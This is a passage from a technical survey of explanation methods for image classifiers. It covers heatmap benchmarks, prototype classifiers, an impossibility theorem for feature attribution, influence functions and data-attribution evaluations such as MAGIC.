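| BagNet, its own heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
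| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

BagNet came first overall, perhaps because it scores small patches separately, and a heatmap can easily display those scores. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Retraining a network changed the mean by up to 0.04, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.85 is too small to be meaningful.

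Correctness was the weakest point. The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. The highest correctness score in the original results was 0.79, for RISE on the vision transformer, which is a rank correlation of only 0.58. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored 0.55, a correlation of 0.10.

Surprisingly, Grad-CAM scored far higher on VGG16, where its averaging step causes errors, than on ResNet-50, where that step loses nothing. One likely reason is that ResNet-50's last activation maps are coarser and the birds' parts are small. This can't be the whole explanation, since every method that works with any network also scored better on VGG16.

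The "ground truth" here depends on how importance is defined. Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance by removing only that part, so occlusion applied to whole parts would get a perfect correctness score by definition. Shapley values could rank the parts differently and lose points, even though they correctly measure a different kind of importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that handles each part separately, which real networks don't necessarily do. They recommend testing on natural images too, since cartoon birds leave out much of the difficulty of real photographs.

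### The dispute over ProtoPNet's score

ProtoPNet did worst in the original results, with a correctness of 0.24. This is equivalent to a rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations seemed to rank the parts in roughly reverse order.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, blamed the boxes, which crudely summarize the detailed map ProtoPNet computes of how similar each place in the picture is to a prototype. In one case the box covered nearly the whole bird, so the eyes got an importance of 333, whereas the map gave them 0. Opłatek and colleagues measured a correctness of 0.73 when they used the maps instead of the boxes.

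They later found a more mundane cause, an error in the FunnyBirds code. Correcting it raised the score from 0.24 to 0.75 with the boxes still in place, and switching to similarity maps added only another 0.08. Opłatek and colleagues say that their conclusions still hold, and the maps do help, but most of the improvement they first reported seems to have come from the error. The corrected figures are:

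| ProtoPNet | Original | Corrected, boxes | Corrected, maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Label kept with only the marked parts | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The third row falls because large boxes mark too many parts, which makes it easy to keep the label. ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.83 is higher than that of any of the 24 combinations in 2023. By the benchmark's formula, ProtoPNet's mean rises from 0.48 to about 0.74, above Grad-CAM on the same type of network but below Integrated Gradients.

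A high correctness score doesn't show that the prototypes make sense to people. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes. Only 51% shared a body part with their prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. These figures fit Kim and colleagues' finding that matched parts often look different to people, although oversized boxes may have affected the figures too.

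Later papers have adopted the benchmark, including *OMENN* (2024) for a new heatmap method and *Tell me why* (2025) for a prototype classifier. It suits prototype methods partly because the exact outline of every part is known. For photographs, researchers often have only a point marking each part and draw a box of fixed size around it.

### The isolation test

Real photographs can supply part of an answer when a classifier makes a specific claim. If it credits a bird's wing with some evidence, it should be able to compute that evidence from the wing alone. This is the idea behind the test in which Tomczyk and colleagues made part-based vision transformers process each region alone. They deleted all the other patches from the transformer's input, and the classifier then combined the results by its usual rule. These are the accuracies on 200 bird species:

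| Classifier | Normal | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

SOP is a useful control because it was designed to process groups of features separately, and it lost only five points. Another control treated the whole picture as a single region. Accuracy stayed the same or nearly so, so the procedure itself does little damage.

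The size of the drop is harder to interpret. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the picture on average, so isolating them removes most of the bird. With larger regions, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts when the researchers cut pictures into arbitrary pieces, which supports the suspicion that unfamiliar input causes part of the loss. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss as the share of the decision that comes from outside the displayed regions.

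### A classifier built from isolated parts

Their proposed repair, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and processes each one alone. It also processes each of the 15 possible pairs, because some species are easier to recognise from two parts together. The score for label $c$ is then an exact sum over parts $k$ and pairs $(u,v)$:

$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{(u,v)} z_c^{(uv)}$$

Each term measures how similar a part or pair is to a learned prototype. The classifier gets 91.9% of the birds right, compared with 92.6% for a version that lets information flow freely between parts. The classifier needs about 3.5 times as much computation, including the preparatory steps, as an ordinary classifier built on the same network.

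The contributions IsoPartFormer gives for each part predict the effect of removing that part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. This comparison favours IsoPartFormer, because removing a part from its input drops the terms that contain that part. When the researchers painted over the part's pixels instead, its correlation was still 0.90.

But the guarantee has a gap, because IsoPartFormer uses the whole picture to locate the object and its parts. Repeating this step after painting over a part lowers the correlation from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the bird's background with one from another photograph changed the predicted species in 21.5% of cases, although the explanation gives the background no credit.

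Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot with 33 people, who each used four kinds of explanation. In one task, they saw explanations for four unnamed species and picked the one they thought was the bird's true species. In the other, they saw a single explanation and judged whether the classifier's hidden answer was right. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the first task and 50% in the second.

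| Explanation | True species picked | Correctness judged |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 50.8% |

IsoPartFormer's lead in the first task was significant only against PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02, not corrected for multiple comparisons). People's choices also matched the classifier's answer most often with IsoPartFormer, at 51.5%, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT. But Grad-CAM was clearly better for judging whether the classifier was right, a task in which people using IsoPartFormer did little better than chance. The pilot is small, and each explanation came with a different classifier. It gives no sign that more faithful explanations help people catch errors.

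### An impossibility theorem

A benchmark can show that a method fails on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP meet both conditions.

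The theorem is about local behaviour, such as whether the score rises or falls when a pixel gets slightly brighter. Suppose someone answers this question by looking only at the attribution. Let $a$ be their lowest success rate over all networks where the score rises, and $b$ the lowest over all networks where it falls. Then

$$a + b \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $a = b = 0.5$, which already reaches the limit. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

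Three functions of a single pixel value $t$ between 0 and 1 show why. The function $f$ is simply $f(t) = t$. The function $g$ rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to 2 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. The function $h$ falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to 0.5 at $t = 0.5$, then rises back to 1 at $t = 1$. The picture has $t = 1$ and the baseline has $t = 0$.

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
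|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With one pixel, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The attribution is 1 for both $f$ and $g$, but darkening the pixel to 0.9 lowers $f$ to 0.9 and raises $g$ to 1.2. The functions $f$ and $h$ are identical from 0.5 upwards, yet their attributions are 1 and 0. So increasing the value of a pixel with a positive attribution can lower the score, and changing a pixel with zero attribution can still affect it.

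The proof extends this argument to whole pictures. It builds a network whose score is a sum of one-pixel functions, so linearity lets each pixel be treated separately. Each function can have any shape near the picture, because the proof can adjust it further away to produce any chosen attribution. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near the picture can therefore have the same attribution. The proof requires a baseline outside this neighbourhood and a model class rich enough to contain the adjusted functions, which neural networks of reasonable size are.

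### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee does not hold for every possible network, but training might rarely produce the networks for which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on small image collections, including CIFAR-10, with ten trained networks for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting whether brightening a single pixel would raise the score and whether that pixel mattered much. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit applications. These results are a reason not to read a heatmap pixel by pixel, but the experiments didn't test whether heatmaps mark the right region, which is what people normally use them for.

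The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear. The plain gradient, for instance, is always right for sufficiently small changes. Complete methods may still be useful for other questions. In the one-pixel example, the attribution of 1 is exactly how far the score would fall if the pixel were set to the baseline. This may be partly why Integrated Gradients did fairly well on FunnyBirds, which tests what happens when a whole part is removed.

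*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features carry overlapping information. If wolves always appear with both snow and a pale sky, one trained network may rely on the snow and an equally accurate one on the sky. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two networks, so a stable ranking, which stays the same, must be wrong about at least one of them. Declaring a tie avoids the conflict, but the ranking is then incomplete because it doesn't show which feature matters more.

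Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to fix the question first and then put it to the network directly. To find out whether the score depends on a pixel, a program can try $n$ random values in a range of width $\delta$ and see whether the score ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the score can't change faster than a rate $L$, the program never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

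$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a change in score of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, five tries give a 92% detection rate. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels, such as a small watermark on an X-ray, would take roughly 20,000 runs of the network for a detection rate above 90%. At the same rate of growth, twenty pixels would take about 200 million runs.

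A narrower question can take far fewer runs to answer. Someone who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on snow can replace the snow with grass in a few dozen photographs and compare the scores, provided the network processes the edited pictures as it would natural ones. Methods such as RISE also query the network many times, though far fewer than the brute-force test does, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it's unclear for which questions these methods provably work.

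## Whether the examples shown reflect what the classifier used

A trained classifier labels a new picture using only its weights, and the explanation program searches the training set afterwards. The images it finds can be faithful in two ways. They may resemble the picture in the features that produced the label, or they may be the images that led the network to give that label during training. An image can meet one condition without the other, so each needs its own test.

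### What a close neighbour establishes

The best argument for nearest neighbours is that the final layer computes its scores from the feature vector alone. If the picture has the feature vector $h$ and training image $i$ has $h_i$, their scores for label $c$ can differ by at most

$$|s_c(x) - s_c(x_i)| \le \lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert h - h_i \rVert$$

When the Euclidean distance is tiny, the network has to give both images nearly the same scores. High cosine similarity doesn't guarantee this, because it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Even with Euclidean distance, the nearest training image may not be close in practice, and then the guarantee is weak.

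Even a very close neighbour shows only that the network treats two images alike. The viewer still has to guess which shared feature mattered to the network, as with matched prototypes or examples of aeroplanes that are all in the sky. With plain nearest neighbours, some of the similarity may have no effect on the label.

### Three tests for similar examples

Hanawa and colleagues ran three tests on 14 methods of choosing similar training examples. They used two image datasets (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), two text datasets and two tabular datasets, and repeated each test ten times with 500 test items.

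The first test is the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. A program ranks all the training examples by relevance to a test item, once using the trained network and once using a randomly initialised one. If the correlation between the two rankings is near zero, the choice of examples depends on what the network learned.

The same-class test counts how often the top-ranked example has the label that the network predicted. For the same-subclass test, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a network to tell these apart. If cats and frogs are in the same merged class, the top-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat. This test uses only items that the network labelled correctly.

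These are some of the results, averaged over the datasets:

| Way of choosing examples | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

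Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine between loss gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the hidden-layer rows leave out the simplest models, which have no hidden layers, and the influence row leaves out the largest network, for which the calculation took too long.

Only the first test concerns faithfulness. The other two measure plausibility, and a method can do well on them without using the network's features. For example, raw pixels do well on the same-class test for handwritten digits and score 0.95 on the same-subclass test.

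The same-subclass test could penalise a faithful explanation. A network that only has to separate A from B doesn't need to distinguish cats from frogs. If it discards the difference, a frog may be the right example to show for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that every method would fail the test with such a network, and they checked whether their networks' features still grouped the original classes. The groups were fairly clear for digits but vague for CIFAR-10.

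The last hidden layer also passed less convincingly than the table suggests. Hanawa and colleagues failed a measure if its rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation above 0.7 on any dataset, as they did for all hidden layers combined (0.78 on digits). For the last hidden layer, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.07 on CIFAR-10, but it was 0.24 on digits and 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets, so part of the ranking on those two datasets came from the data and not from training.

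These results don't transfer directly to the 2020 preference survey. In the small convolutional network, the last hidden layer holds the average of each activation map. The survey's program, ExMatchina, compared the maps cell by cell, and Hanawa and colleagues did not test the layer with the full maps on its own. That layer may well depend on training too, but we can't conclude this from the averaged features passing the test.

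Passing the randomisation test can mean little. Influence functions passed it, but on CIFAR-10 their top image had the predicted label only 10% of the time, the same as a random choice among ten classes. They favour training images with large gradients, just as the dot product favours those with long vectors. Using a cosine, which cancels the size of the gradients, raised the average same-class score to 0.779, but the score on CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network was still only 0.12.

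However, a low same-class score doesn't show that influence functions are wrong, because the training image whose removal would affect a prediction most may have a different label from the image being classified. Checking their estimates requires removing training images and retraining the classifier.

### Scoring predictions about missing images

Removing one image and retraining usually changes a network so little that random variation can hide the effect. Researchers therefore remove many images at once. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which a program computes for one test picture in four steps:

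1. It draws random sets of training images $S_1, \ldots, S_M$, each containing, for example, 1% of the training set.
2. It retrains the network without each set and records how much the loss on the test picture changes. This is the true change, $\Delta(S_j)$.
3. It predicts each change by adding up the attribution method's estimates for the missing images, $\hat\Delta(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} a_i$, where $a_i$ is the estimated effect of removing image $i$.
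4. It calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and true changes.

Suppose the predicted changes for four sets are 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, and the true changes are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.09. The method has reversed the order of the two smallest changes, so the score is 0.8. The score ignores scale, so a method that predicted changes ten times too large could still get a perfect 1.

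For CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is 500 images, while an explanation usually shows three to ten. A high score is evidence that the estimates are good overall, but it doesn't show that removing the few images displayed would change the label.

### Influence functions in deep networks

Koh and Liang got good results from influence functions with a network of about 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, looked for the conditions under which influence functions stop giving good results. They started with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They then compared the estimated influence of the most important training examples with the result of retraining.

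The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates also got much worse in networks more than about five layers deep. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to curvature. Influence functions assume that the curvature of the loss stays the same as the weights change, and the loss curved more sharply in deeper networks.

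Influence estimates for larger networks have another source of error, because nobody can compute the Hessian of these networks exactly. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even retraining without one image gave noisy results, partly because of how the training converged. Some of the disagreement there may therefore come from the retraining results rather than the influence estimates. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, consider the reason for the fragility still unclear.

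Another explanation, from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which builds on *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), is that in a modern network the formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network rather than retraining it. The adjustment would make the network fit one training example better or worse while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to what they were. This effect is well defined, but an accurate estimate of it can be a poor guide to retraining. Researchers have built newer methods on this idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

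### Near-exact predictions with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the training run. The method starts from the finished network's loss on one test image and works back through every training step. At each step, it calculates how giving each training image slightly more weight would have changed the final loss. Summing these effects over all steps gives each training image's exact influence on that loss for very small changes in its weight.

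When a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. Its predictions were also the right size, while the two main rival methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. The predictions become less accurate as the removed share grows towards 20%, because a linear estimate gets worse further from the original training set.

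Part of this improvement comes from predicting something different. Training involves chance, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Suppose two runs without a certain image give losses of 0.2 and 0.4. A method that perfectly predicts the average, 0.3, is still wrong by 0.1 for each network. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the random choices and predict how a particular network would have behaved if trained on other data. This is the right prediction for explaining a classifier already in use, but the earlier methods are designed to predict the average, so the comparison puts them at some disadvantage.

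Explaining one picture with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For the small CIFAR-10 network, this takes 15 minutes on one A100, a powerful data-centre chip. That is practical for investigating a single serious error, but far too slow for showing a user examples next to every label.

The method also needs the training run, not just the finished network and its training images. The run has to be smooth, so that small changes in the weight given to an image have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't account for what the network learned in those steps.

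Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost of explaining many pictures at once. One backward pass can measure the influence on any weighted combination of test pictures, so they choose a few informative combinations and estimate the rest from these. For 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the scores were:

| Backward passes | 1% of images removed | 5% removed |
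|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The shortcut is therefore half as accurate but needs only about a fifth of the passes, though each pass also needs an extra forward calculation. A second method in the same paper estimates the table of influence values much more closely, with an error of 16% after 100 passes, but has a lower score of 0.34. The error depends mostly on the test pictures with the largest influence values, while the score counts every picture equally, so a method can have almost no error and still do badly for most pictures.

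### Which change to the training set?

Two exact methods can rank the same images differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that every estimate of influence depends on three choices, and that researchers often mistake a difference in these choices for an error:

- the behaviour to explain, such as the loss, the score for the label, or its lead over the next label
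- the change to the training set, such as removing an image or giving it more weight
- the way the network responds, such as a single training step or full retraining

One test used a simple linear classifier of clothing pictures, for which the answers could be computed almost exactly. Ranking training images by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. The ranking after one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from influence functions. Gradient similarity and influence functions can therefore give unrelated rankings even when both are accurate.

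An explanation depends just as much on which behaviour it is meant to explain. A training image that led the network to respond to pointed ears might raise the scores for "wolf" and "husky" by two points each. The image would rank high as a reason for the wolf score, but it would not explain why the label is "wolf" rather than "husky".

Li and colleagues also tested the methods by giving a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranking all the training images by how much they seemed to harm predictions on a trusted set. With one gradient method, 54% of the images in the top tenth were mislabelled when harm was measured by the loss, and 83% when it was measured by the score for the correct label. Removing the top tenth and retraining raised accuracy by 1.1 points using the loss ranking and 3.2 points using the score ranking.

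Similarity between features found 22%, barely more than the 20% for random selection. This is unsurprising, since the similarity score doesn't use labels. When neighbours are used as an explanation, a person normally sees their labels and might notice that one is wrong. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Similar images and influential images

The training image nearest to the picture being classified may have had little effect on the network. If it is one of twenty almost identical photographs, the network would have learned the same thing from the other nineteen. An image that the network fits badly can have much more influence, as with representer points. An influential image also need not look like the picture being classified. For example, images of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise fish.

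Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ran two tests on CIFAR-10, and different methods did best in each. In the first, they took 100 correctly labelled test pictures, removed the training images that a method ranked highest for each, and retrained the network from scratch. A method does better on this test if its removals cause more errors. They considered only training images with the same label as the test picture, so that no method could gain an advantage just by favouring that label. TRAK, a fast approximation of influence, did best of the existing methods, with results close to those of the new methods they propose. Feature similarity was less effective.

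For the second test, they deliberately caused an error by putting a small black-and-white pattern in the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images and changing those images' labels. Cats with the pattern were labelled "deer", and the network learned to call any cat with the pattern a deer. For each test picture of a cat with the pattern, the correct examples to show were the 50 altered cats from the training set.

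Feature similarity found 98.5% of these images among its top 50. TRAK found 0.9%, about the same as random selection, and a modern version of influence functions found 5.8%. These two methods may have done poorly because the 50 images were interchangeable, so each made little difference by itself. The feature similarity result is good evidence that neighbours can reflect what a network used, at least when a single strong cue dominates its features. The neighbours would also help a viewer, because a row of cats labelled "deer" is an obvious sign that something is wrong.

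Together, the two tests show that neither kind of example can replace the other. Similar images are more useful for investigating a suspected cue, whether planted or accidental, while finding out which data a prediction depends on requires an estimate of influence.

None of these experiments collected people's opinions of the images. The same-class test is only a rough substitute, but it suggests that many influential images would puzzle a user. People in the 2020 survey saw only nearest neighbours, so their strong preference for examples doesn't apply to influential images.

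### Classifiers that predict from their neighbours

One way to ensure that the examples matter is to let them decide the label. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, train an ordinary ResNet-18 but don't use its final scores. For a new picture, their program takes the features from one layer, finds the $k$ training images with the highest cosine similarity, and outputs their most common label. Each image has one vote, so with $k = 10$ the votes of the ten images shown fully determine the label. The part-matching classifiers that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested with birds work on the same principle.

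These examples are faithful because the neighbours shown are the ones that vote on the label. If seven of the ten are cats and three are dogs, the program outputs "cat", and a user can quickly delete any of the images and repeat the vote. This test only shows how deleting the images changes the vote. The network learned its features from the same training set, and it might have learned different ones without those images.

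The examples reflect what the new classifier used, not what the original network used. Dong and colleagues report that the vote was about as accurate as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with features from layer 16 or 19. But two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of pictures, so the vote's examples may not explain the original network's label.

The result also depends on the layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply at layer 15, although layers on either side of it worked well. The number of neighbours made little difference. For a picture of a blue car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours, middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and late layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. Each set correctly explains the vote at its own layer, but a user who sees only one set could easily assume it shows how the network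 represents cars in general.

The reason the program counted these images as similar remains unexplained. Dong and colleagues note that six of the blue car's ten neighbours were also blue, and suggest that colour plays a secondary role. The neighbours alone can't establish this, because blue cars may also share a shape or a background. Recolouring the car and repeating the search would be a better test.

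The program could also show which features contributed most to the match. In the earlier example, the picture had the features (2, 1, 0) and training image A had (4, 2, 1). Their dot product is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10, so the first feature accounts for 80% of it. If that feature responds to snow, the user learns that the match is mostly due to snow. In a real network, the features have no labels, and finding out what one responds to requires another explanation.
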